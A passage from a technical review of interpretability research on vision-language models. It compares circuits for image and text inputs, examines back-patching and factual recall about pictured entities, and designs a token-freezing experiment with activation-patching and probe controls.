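They removed photos that gave the answer away, such as one of a basketball player holding a ball. The two forms are still not equally hard. In the ordering task, the sentence lists the colours from left to right, so the model doesn't have to find any objects.

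### Circuits for images and for text

A circuit is a small set of model components that is sufficient for a task. Nikankin and colleagues treated each attention head and each feed-forward neuron at each position as a separate component. Using gradients, they estimated how much the answer would change if a component's output came from a prompt with a different answer. They kept the highest-scoring components and gave all the others their outputs from that second prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

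F = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

D is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the second prompt's answer. D_full is the value of D in the intact model, and D_none is its value when every component is replaced. The researchers took the smallest circuit with F above 80%. On average, it contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images, which take up more positions.

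They then measured how much the two circuits overlap, on a scale where 0% is the overlap expected by chance and 100% means the circuits are identical. They also swapped one part of a circuit at a time for its counterpart from the other circuit.

| Positions | Overlap between the circuits | Faithfulness after swapping this part |
|---|---|---|
| Data (the image, or the words in its place) | About 0% | Falls to the level of random components |
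| Question | 12% | Stays high |
| Last position of the prompt | 38% | Stays high |

The model thus uses largely different components for images and text when it processes the question and produces the final answer, but those components do similar work. At the data positions, the work seems to differ between images and text.

The swap at the data positions also helps test whether the layers compute on visual tokens. The connector's vectors still come from the correct image because the analysis doesn't treat them as components, but most of the updates come from another image. If the updates were a common shift, the same for every image, the swap would do no harm. But a token with updates from another image contains traces of both images, which could mislead the model even if it didn't need the correct updates. The reported score also averages swaps in both directions, and the researchers had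 to ignore positions within the data because words and patches don't correspond one to one. The swap is therefore only moderate evidence against a common shift.

### What back-patching gained

Nikankin and colleagues back-patched one, three or five neighbouring layers at a time in three models. They tried many pairs of source and destination layers and reported the best pair for each model and task. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points, which closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between images and text. The table shows results for three of the tasks.

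| Task and model | Text accuracy | Image accuracy | Gain in points | Share of gap closed | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Qwen2-VL-7B | 97.4% | 92.6% | 2.1 | 44% | 15 → 5 |
| Sentiment, Pixtral-12B | 98.3% | 69.7% | 17.8 | 62% | 37 → 19 |
| Sentiment, Gemma-3-12B | 98.7% | 92.6% | 5.5 | 90% | 23 → 3 |
| Ordering, Qwen2-VL-7B | 86.8% | 74.2% | 0.6 | 5% | 18 → 15 |
| Ordering, Pixtral-12B | 77.4% | 80.6% | 4.0 | No gap | 32 → 22 |
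| Ordering, Gemma-3-12B | 76.1% | 46.0% | 1.5 | 5% | 34 → 24 |
| Factual recall, Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.5% | 68.1% | 0.3 | 6% | 11 → 6 |
| Factual recall, Pixtral-12B | 83.4% | 45.0% | 2.4 | 6% | 32 → 18 |
| Factual recall, Gemma-3-12B | 80.7% | 66.5% | 1.8 | 13% | 34 → 20 |

These nine gains average 4.0 points, so the six for counting and arithmetic must average about 5.5. Back-patching closed 32% of the gap overall, but the results were uneven. It closed much of the gap on sentiment and very little on ordering and factual recall. Extra processing of visual tokens might have been expected to help most with ordering, which depends on relations between parts of the image.

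Choosing the best layers on the same questions used to measure the gains inflates those gains, and Nikankin and colleagues don't mention using separate questions. They describe searching several hundred combinations of layers per model, but the search was apparently wider, since four of the five best settings for the 28-layer Qwen2-VL fall outside the range they give. If each combination changed 50 of 1,000 answers, with each change equally likely to make an answer right or wrong, the best of 200 independent combinations would seem to gain about 2 points. The real inflation is probably smaller because neighbouring settings give similar results. Chance alone could still produce gains of 0.3 or 0.6 points, but not Pixtral's gain of 17.8 points.

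Accuracy also rose on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, from 65.0% to 68.2% for Qwen2-VL, from 62.2% to 66.2% for Pixtral and from 65.7% to 70.3% for Gemma. The researchers searched for good settings here too, but chance matters less with this many questions, so the larger gains are probably real.

### The control with text inputs

Back-patching gives visual tokens extra computation, which might help regardless of what the tokens contain. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the words in the text versions. Words are already in text format, so any gain there should come from the extra computation. In about 79% of cases, the text versions gained less than the image versions.

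But the text versions often had little room to improve. Gemma scored 98.7% on the text version of the sentiment task, so that version could gain at most 1.3 points, while the image version gained 5.5. The 79% also seems to count every pair of layers tried, including pairs that lowered accuracy in both versions but less for images. Factual recall was an exception. Qwen2-VL and Gemma scored 73.5% and 80.7% on it in text, and the text version did better than the image version in more than half of the cases.

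A second experiment repeated the back-patching up to ten times. Accuracy fell after the first round in all but one combination of model and task, so more passes don't generally help, though one extra pass still might. Nikankin and colleagues attribute the decline to vectors becoming less and less like those the layers received in training.

### Recalling facts about a pictured entity

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) examined factual recall more closely in *Too Late to Recall*. When a question names the Perito Moreno Glacier, early feed-forward blocks at the name's token positions retrieve facts about it, such as that it is in Argentina. When the question uses a photo instead, the model must first recognise the glacier. If it does so only in the middle layers, the early blocks that could supply the fact have already run. Venhoff and colleagues call this the two-hop problem.

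They tested 14 models with photos from Wikipedia and counted only questions about entities the model could name. Each model answered 1,000 such questions from the photo, and its underlying text model answered them from the name. For models trained on images from the start, the same model apparently answered from the name instead. In the columns with reasoning, the models first wrote a few sentences about the entity.

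| Model | Name | Photo | Name, with reasoning | Photo, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 41% | 24% | 45% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 36% | 31% | 42% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
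| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 46% | 46% | 53% | 57% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75% | 71% | 79% | 77% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 66% | 63% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

Without reasoning, 11 of the 14 models did worse from the photo. The exceptions were the two Gemma models and the larger Qwen2.5-VL, and the smaller Qwen2.5-VL did only slightly worse. Venhoff and colleagues attribute this to Gemma being trained on images from the start and Qwen2.5-VL having very large amounts of multimodal training.

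Gemma-3-12B shows no gap here but a 14-point gap in Nikankin and colleagues' test, probably because their test also includes people and places the model doesn't recognise. If so, much of that gap comes from failed recognition, which back-patching is less likely to fix.

Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the entity's name or to the visual tokens and estimated which layers' outputs mattered to the answer. In the text models, early layers at the name and later layers at the last position mattered. In the three LLaVA models they examined with a photo, only the later layers at the last position mattered. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, early layers at the visual tokens mattered too, so they seem to compute something useful there. This fits Hartman and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5-VL lost far more accuracy than the LLaVA-1.5 models when visual tokens skipped the first four layers.

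It is less certain that LLaVA's visual tokens identify the entity late. Venhoff and colleagues trained probes to recognise 50 kinds of object at each layer. The probes did poorly on the LLaVA models until the middle-to-late layers, but well on Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL throughout. However, the probes read the average vector of the question's positions, not the visual tokens, so they show when the object's identity reaches the question. The visual tokens may have held it from the start, in a form that the early feed-forward blocks couldn't use.

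### What restores recall

For each of the three LLaVA models, Venhoff and colleagues selected 100 questions that the text model had answered correctly and the vision-language model had not. They took the outputs of the text model's early feed-forward blocks at the entity's name and inserted them into the vision-language model's early layers, using a gradient-based search to choose the positions. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% with random positions and 13% with back-patching.

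They take the 35% as evidence that the early blocks' outputs are what was missing. But the inserted outputs come from a run that was given the name, so they may already contain the answer. The search also favoured positions that made the text model's answer more likely, and for these questions that answer was always correct. Random placement had no such guidance, so the search may explain part of the difference between 35% and 16%.

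The 13% for back-patching is not comparable with the gains Nikankin and colleagues report either. It covers only questions the model got wrong without back-patching, so it leaves out any correct answers that back-patching might have spoiled.

Reasoning in words is a more natural remedy, since a name the model writes passes through the early layers like any other word. It closed the gap for both Pixtral models and halved it for LLaVA-1.5-13B, but LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse. Some of the improvement must have another source, because with reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 8 points higher from the photo than from the name. The photos may contain clues beyond the entity's identity, and the prompt for photos also asked for slightly longer reasoning.

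Work from 2026 suggests that recognition is now often the larger problem. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) concluded that models that reason before answering are limited more by recognising the entity than by recalling the fact. In cases where the models had mistaken the entity for another, they answered 84.9% correctly when the question named it. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) separates errors where the model doesn't know the fact from errors where it knows the fact but can't recall it from the image. To address the second kind, it adds the model's own guess at the entity's name to the question, without adding any facts.

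*GraphSeer* (2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, on two sets of 500 questions about pictured entities. The model answered 6% and 11% correctly from the photo, and 8% and 14% when the question named the entity. It could name the pictured entity in only 35% and 47% of cases. The answer scores include entities the model couldn't recognise, which Venhoff and colleagues' test excluded, so the gap between photo and named questions need not come from late recognition.

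### Why late tokens can help when early ones do no harm

Gains from back-patching can be consistent with the results of the early-to-late swaps by Ghosh and colleagues and by Shanbhag and colleagues. A late swap can be harmless only because the text tokens have already received information from the image, whereas back-patching changes the visual tokens before that happens.

Ghosh and colleagues combined image vectors from a late layer with text vectors from an early layer, which made the output worse. This resembles the start of a back-patched run, but they continued from the later layer, so the text vectors skipped the layers in between. Back-patching continues from the earlier layer, so the text gets its full processing.

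At least in Pixtral, then, visual tokens from different layers are not interchangeable. But the computing account requires that the ordinary model's answers depend on what its late layers do to visual tokens, and a gain from back-patching doesn't show that. If anything, the gain suggests that those updates normally come too late to help much.

The gain could come from content the layers computed for the particular image, from a change of format or from the second pass through the layers. Nikankin and colleagues favour the change of format. They found that the highest cosine similarity between each visual token and the words of the matching text at the same layer rose with depth. But Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the input can resemble text from the middle layers, which a comparison within one layer would miss. And Gemma still gained even though its visual tokens were close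 to the matching text through most of the network. Nikankin and colleagues note that moving tokens to layers 3 to 5, where the similarity was still low, worked best for Gemma on counting, arithmetic and sentiment.

A token's format can affect how much attention its position gets. Shanbhag and colleagues replaced a few visual tokens at the input of PaliGemma-3B with the most similar words from the photo's caption, and attention to those positions rose. They attribute the rise to format alone, assuming that the meaning stayed the same. But a caption word can also add content, and they didn't test whether the answers improved.

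Two controls would separate the explanations. The first would remove the second pass. The experimenter would insert the visual tokens from layer s after layer d, keep them fixed until layer s, and then let them continue normally. Each visual token would get every layer's update only once, but the text could still read the layer-s tokens at earlier layers. If the gain disappeared, it came from the second pass.

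To distinguish content from format, the experimenter could use other images to fit a single linear map from the tokens at layer d to those at layer s, then insert the mapped tokens instead of the real late ones. The map can shift or rotate all the tokens in the same way, but it can't combine information from different patches. If the mapped tokens gave the full gain, a fixed change of format would be enough to explain it. If the map fitted well but only the real late tokens helped, the layers between d and s would have added something specific to the image.

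## Designing a test that separates the two accounts

A fair test must stop updates to the visual tokens while still letting the text tokens attend to them, in layers where the answer still depends on that attention. This requires running an open model and editing its vectors between layers, but no training. The test works best for models that place the image before the question, because their visual tokens don't depend on the question.

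### Freezing the tokens but not the reading

Write x(l) for a visual token after layer l, and x(0) for the vector from the connector. The model runs normally up to layer k. In every later layer l, the token keeps its old vector, and the layer uses its own matrices to compute a new key and value from it (after the usual normalisation):

x(l) = x(k)

key in layer l = W_K(l) x(k)

value in layer l = W_V(l) x(k)

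The text positions attend to these keys and values and get all their normal updates.

Two checks catch programming errors. First, freezing only in the last layer must leave the output unchanged, and Yuan and colleagues report an effect of zero for that layer. Second, if the answer has several words, the model must generate each new word using the frozen keys and values, not ones left over from a normal run.

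The other conditions differ only in what happens to the visual tokens after layer k. In the table, a and f are a layer's attention and feed-forward outputs for a visual token, and y is the token at the same position in another image.

| Condition | Visual token after layer l | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | x(l−1) + a + f | Upper reference |
| No image | None, in any layer | Lower reference |
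| Wrong image | y(l) | Whether the text still reads the image after layer k |
| Frozen | x(k) | No change |
| Average updates | x(k) + average of the normal x(l) − x(k) | Common shift |
| No attention among visual tokens | x(l−1) + a without content from other visual tokens + f | Whether private change is enough, or the model needs exchange |
| No feed-forward updates | x(l−1) + a + average f | Whether the model needs private change |
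| Another image's updates | x(k) + y(l) − y(k) | Whether the answer follows image-specific updates |

The averages come from separate images. A hundred should be enough, since Chowdhury and colleagues tried between 1 and 500 examples and found a similar pattern across layers each time. The keys and values must stay real here, unlike in their method.

Blocking attention among the visual tokens would increase their other attention weights. A less disruptive version keeps the weights but, when updating each visual token, replaces the other visual tokens' value vectors with the layer's average value vector. Each token then receives the usual amount from its neighbours but almost no information about what they show. The feed-forward condition uses the average f for the same purpose, since this leaves the common shift in place.

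Layer k must come while the text tokens are still taking in information from the visual tokens. *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (2026) describes a quick way to find these layers without knowing the correct answers. It removes the visual tokens from a given layer onwards and counts how often the first word of the answer changes. On 192 questions about videos, fewer than 3% of answers changed in three recent models when the tokens were removed after two thirds of the layers, so freezing them that late would test almost nothing. The depth will differ for other tasks, so the wrong-image condition still has to confirm it for each one.

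### The retained share

Because a model can guess many answers without the image, the measure should be the retained share, the part of the image's benefit that survives:

R = (frozen − no image) / (full − no image)

The score is 1 if the frozen model does as well as the normal model, and 0 if it does no better than a model without the image. Palacios and colleagues used the same scale and note that the score can fall below 0 when a change does more harm than removing the image, or rise above 1 when a change improves on the normal model.

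The numbers in the next table are invented. Suppose a model answers two yes/no questions about each photo, with k = 8. The object question is whether there is a cup in the photo. The spatial comparison is whether the cup is closer to the lamp than to the book, and it uses only photos with all three objects. Each photo has a partner whose correct answer is the opposite, and the partner supplies the wrong image and the other image's updates.

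| Condition (invented numbers) | Object: accuracy | Object: R | Spatial: accuracy | Spatial: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 90% | 1 | 76% | 1 |
| No image | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Wrong image | 22% | – | 28% | – |
| Frozen | 86% | 0.90 | 58% | 0.31 |
| Average updates | 88% | 0.95 | 59% | 0.35 |
| No attention among visual tokens | 88% | 0.95 | 60% | 0.38 |
| No feed-forward updates | 88% | 0.95 | 73% | 0.88 |
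| Another image's updates | 84% | 0.85 | 43% | −0.27 |

For the spatial comparison, R = (58 − 50) / (76 − 50) = 0.31, so the frozen model keeps only 31% of what the image contributed, even though it keeps 76% of the raw score (58/76).

With the wrong image, accuracy falls far below 50% because the model mostly gives the partner's answer. The text therefore still depends on the image after layer 8 in both tasks, so the frozen scores are informative. Without the later updates to the visual tokens, accuracy barely changes on the object question but drops on the spatial comparison. Average updates barely restore it, so a common shift can't explain the loss. Removing only the exchange between visual tokens causes most of the same loss. A model with these results would only carry information in its visual tokens for the object question, but would compute on them for the spatial comparison.

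### How many questions

If F, C and N are the frozen, full and no-image accuracies as fractions, and N is fixed at 0.5, the standard error of R over n questions is roughly

√(F(1 − F) + R² C(1 − C)) / (√n × (C − N))

With 200 questions, the 95% intervals in the example are 0.90 ± 0.15 for the object question and 0.31 ± 0.27 for the spatial comparison. With 1,000 questions, they narrow to ± 0.07 and ± 0.12. The formula treats errors in the frozen and full runs as independent, but the same questions tend to be hard in both, which makes the real intervals narrower. A bootstrap accounts for this by drawing pairs of photos at random with replacement, recomputing R, repeating both steps a few thousand times and taking the middle 95% of the results. It has to resample whole pairs because questions about the same or matched photos aren't independent.

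The benefit of the image, C − N, matters as much as the number of questions. If the image adds only 5 points, the interval can be about ± 0.7 even with 1,000 questions. A benchmark like that can't test either account, even if its raw scores are high.

Small samples are risky for choosing layers too. Chowdhury and colleagues chose theirs with 100 questions per benchmark. When they set the tolerated loss at 1%, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on the 2,017 test questions of ScienceQA fell from 75.2% to 65.3%. Part of that drop may come from checking early and late layers separately, but 100 questions are also too few to detect a 1% loss reliably. An experimenter should either choose k on one set of photos and report results on another, or report R for every k tested.

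### Choosing the questions

Matched pairs remove the advantage a model gets from text alone. A model without the image gives the same answer to both members of a pair, so it gets exactly one right and scores 50%, whatever it assumes about cups and lamps. To prevent refusals, the experimenter can directly compare the scores the model assigns to "yes" and "no" instead of letting it write freely. Longer answers would need a separate test, since Ghosh and colleagues found that such answers depend on the visual tokens in more layers.

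The spatial questions should require the model to relate several patches. Comparing two is a weak test because a text position can read both and compare them, as in the two-patch example. Tracing a line is more demanding. Each generated image could show two marked dots with 5, 10 or 20 patches between them, and the model would have to say whether one line connects the dots. If visual tokens exchange information to follow the line, R should fall as the line gets longer. Some open models may fail the long versions even without any intervention, and the long versions would then be useless for testing those models.

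Any disturbance may also reduce accuracy more on hard questions, so the test needs a control task that is as hard as line tracing but depends on only one place in the image, such as naming a faint colour at a marked point. The experimenter can adjust the faintness until the full model scores the same on both tasks. If freezing then reduces accuracy much more on line tracing than on colour naming, difficulty is unlikely to be the explanation.

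### What activation patching can prove

Several of these conditions are forms of activation patching, and guides written for text models apply to them. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares adding random noise to a word's vector with replacing the word with a similar one. In GPT-2, certain attention heads gave 58% of their attention to the name that was the correct answer. When a different name replaced the key word, the heads kept this pattern and attended to the new correct name. Noise split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%, so it disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. For images, the equivalent of replacing the word is using a matched photo as the wrong image, rather than noise or a grey square.

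The difference between the two photos determines what the test can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of changing a landmark in a prompt, which reveals where a model handles the landmark but not where it handles the language. Likewise, moving the cup between photos tests the processing of position, and removing it from one photo tests recognition. Mirroring a photo is an easy way to reverse left and right, but it also reverses any writing.

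Heimersheim and Nanda also distinguish between damaging a normal run, which tests whether a part is necessary, and repairing a damaged one, which tests whether it is sufficient. Damaging one part has no effect if another can do the same job, and repairing one part has no effect if the job also needs another that is still damaged. Freezing tests necessity, so it would miss visual updates that the model normally uses but can replace with computation at text positions. Adding another image's updates complements freezing because it pushes the answer toward the one for that image, as well as removing information. If the answer changes accordingly, the model uses what the updates contain, although they may only repeat what the token already held.

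A repair starts from the frozen run and restores normal visual tokens in a few layers. This helps locate the useful updates, but the effects of separate layers needn't add up. Zhang and Nanda found that patching several neighbouring layers together had up to 1.75 times the peak effect of patching each layer alone and adding the results. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why. When one part of a model gets a replacement vector, the measured effect includes an interaction with everything left unchanged. They prove that its possible size grows with the distance between the original and the replacement. Removing attention and feed-forward updates separately therefore can't reveal what removing both would do. The interaction is

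full − no attention − no feed-forward + neither

In the invented spatial example, where average updates stand for "neither", this is 76 − 60 − 73 + 59 = 2 points, which is small enough to ignore.

Accuracy can also hide a partial effect, because it changes only when an answer flips. Both guides recommend the logit difference instead, which here is the score of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. Without an image, it averages exactly zero over a matched pair, so the retained share is the frozen difference divided by the full one. If this share drops while accuracy stays the same, freezing has made the model less sure without changing its answers. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text, is a poor choice. Yuan and colleagues found that it changes little even without an image, because the model can still write a plausible response.

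### Damage from unnatural inputs

Layer 20 never receives vectors from layer 8 during training, so a model with frozen visual tokens may fail because those inputs are unfamiliar. *From Inheritance to Saturation* appears to report such a case. In the deep layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the visual tokens lowered GQA accuracy only from 60.7 to 59.7, but freezing them lowered it to 41.2. On OCRBench, removal lowered the score from 848 to 698, and freezing lowered it to 117. If both changes covered the same layers, the frozen tokens must have interfered with the model's processing on GQA, because it did almost as well there without them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, by contrast, freezing did much less harm than removal.

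Results from one model don't carry over to its successor either. *Attend, Transform, or Silence* froze visual tokens in 20 layers, chosen with Yuan and colleagues' method. Qwen3-VL-8B then kept 97.1% of its average score, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept only 75.7%.

Every freezing experiment should therefore include a run that removes the visual tokens after layer k. If the model scores lower with frozen tokens than with the tokens removed, missing updates alone can't explain the loss. Another check uses linear maps like the one suggested for back-patching. For each later layer l, the experimenter fits a map from x(k) to the normal x(l) on other images, then applies it to each frozen token separately. If the maps restore the score, the model didn't need the visual tokens to exchange information after layer k. *Just MLPs* (2026) trains small adapters in each layer in a similar way, to save computation.

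Vector length hardly matters when a token is frozen, because of the normalisation, but it matters when the experimenter adds a vector to a token. Average updates are shorter than real ones because the image-specific parts cancel out. For example, if every update has a shared part of length 3 and an image-specific part of length 4 at right angles to it, each update has length 5 but their average has length 3. Adding the average therefore changes the token's direction less than a real update would. Updates from another image aren't shortened by averaging, and scaling each one to the length of the update it replaces removes any remaining difference in length.

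A correct answer after an intervention can also be misleading, because the edited vector may have activated pathways that are normally inactive. Grant and Han (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such vectors pernicious, and call an unnatural vector harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four text models, so they knew which interventions succeeded only because of them. The obvious check for these interventions, the distance between the edited vector and its nearest normal vectors, did worse than chance on one of the two tasks in every model.

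Liu and Chen got better results from a check further downstream. They limited each later feed-forward neuron to its range in normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the answer's lead disappeared. This identified most false successes when single neurons left their normal range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. An experimenter can apply the same limits at the last text position of a frozen run. If the answers stay correct, they at least don't depend on extreme activity in single neurons.

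### Controls for probes

Probes can help explain what the updates contribute, but a flexible probe may learn a task on its own. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed testing for this with a control task in which each word has a random label that stays the same in every sentence. A probe can solve the control task only by memorising the labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

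| Probe for parts of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large one can memorise almost anything. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. In the text model ELMo, the first layer had higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

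Image patches have no word identity, so one option for the control is to sort the connector's vectors into a few hundred clusters and give each cluster a random label. Position needs its own control, because sky is usually at the top of a photo. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels among vectors that share a position in a chain of reasoning. Shuffling patch labels the same way keeps "sky" common at the top but breaks its link with the particular photo. If a probe does equally well on the shuffled labels, it has learned only where things usually are.

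However, selectivity depends on the vectors as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the vectors came from a randomly initialised model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble a real language task. In a vision-language model, selectivity could rise with depth just because the original cluster becomes harder to recover. Reporting both accuracies for each layer is safer than reporting only their difference.

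The experimenter should test the vision encoder's output and the connector's output with the same probe, training photos and number of attempts as the language model's layers. If the experimenter picks the best of many layers or value vectors, the photos used to pick it have to be different from those used for the final score. To connect a gain over the encoder with the model's behaviour, the experimenter has to show that the model does worse on the same task when the visual tokens are kept frozen at a layer before the gain.

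### From results to conclusions

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The wrong image after layer k doesn't change the answers | Settles nothing about updates, because the text no longer depends on the image there |
| The wrong image changes the answers, and R stays near 1 with frozen tokens, even on questions about many patches | The model can do without the later updates, which supports the carrying account for these tasks and layers |
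| R is low with frozen tokens, but average updates restore it | Common shift, a version of the carrying account |
| Average updates don't restore R, removing attention among visual tokens is harmless, and removing feed-forward updates is costly | Private change, which supports the computing account |
| Average updates don't restore R, and removing attention among visual tokens hurts line tracing much more than an equally hard question about one place | Exchange, which supports the computing account |
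| R is near 1 with frozen tokens, but answers follow another image's updates | The model reads image-specific updates but has a substitute for them, or they repeat what the tokens already held |
| Frozen tokens give a lower score than removing the tokens | Settles nothing until a linear map or another control corrects for the unnatural inputs |
| Every intervention hurts all tasks about equally | Settles nothing, because general disruption could explain it |
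| The image adds only a few points, or the interval for R covers both high and low values | Settles nothing; the test needs better questions or more of them |
| A probe improves with depth, but R stays near 1 when the tokens are frozen before the improvement | The layers make information easier to extract, but the answers don't need the change |
| R is low in the original model, but a model retrained without the updates does well | The task doesn't require the updates, but the original model may still compute with them |
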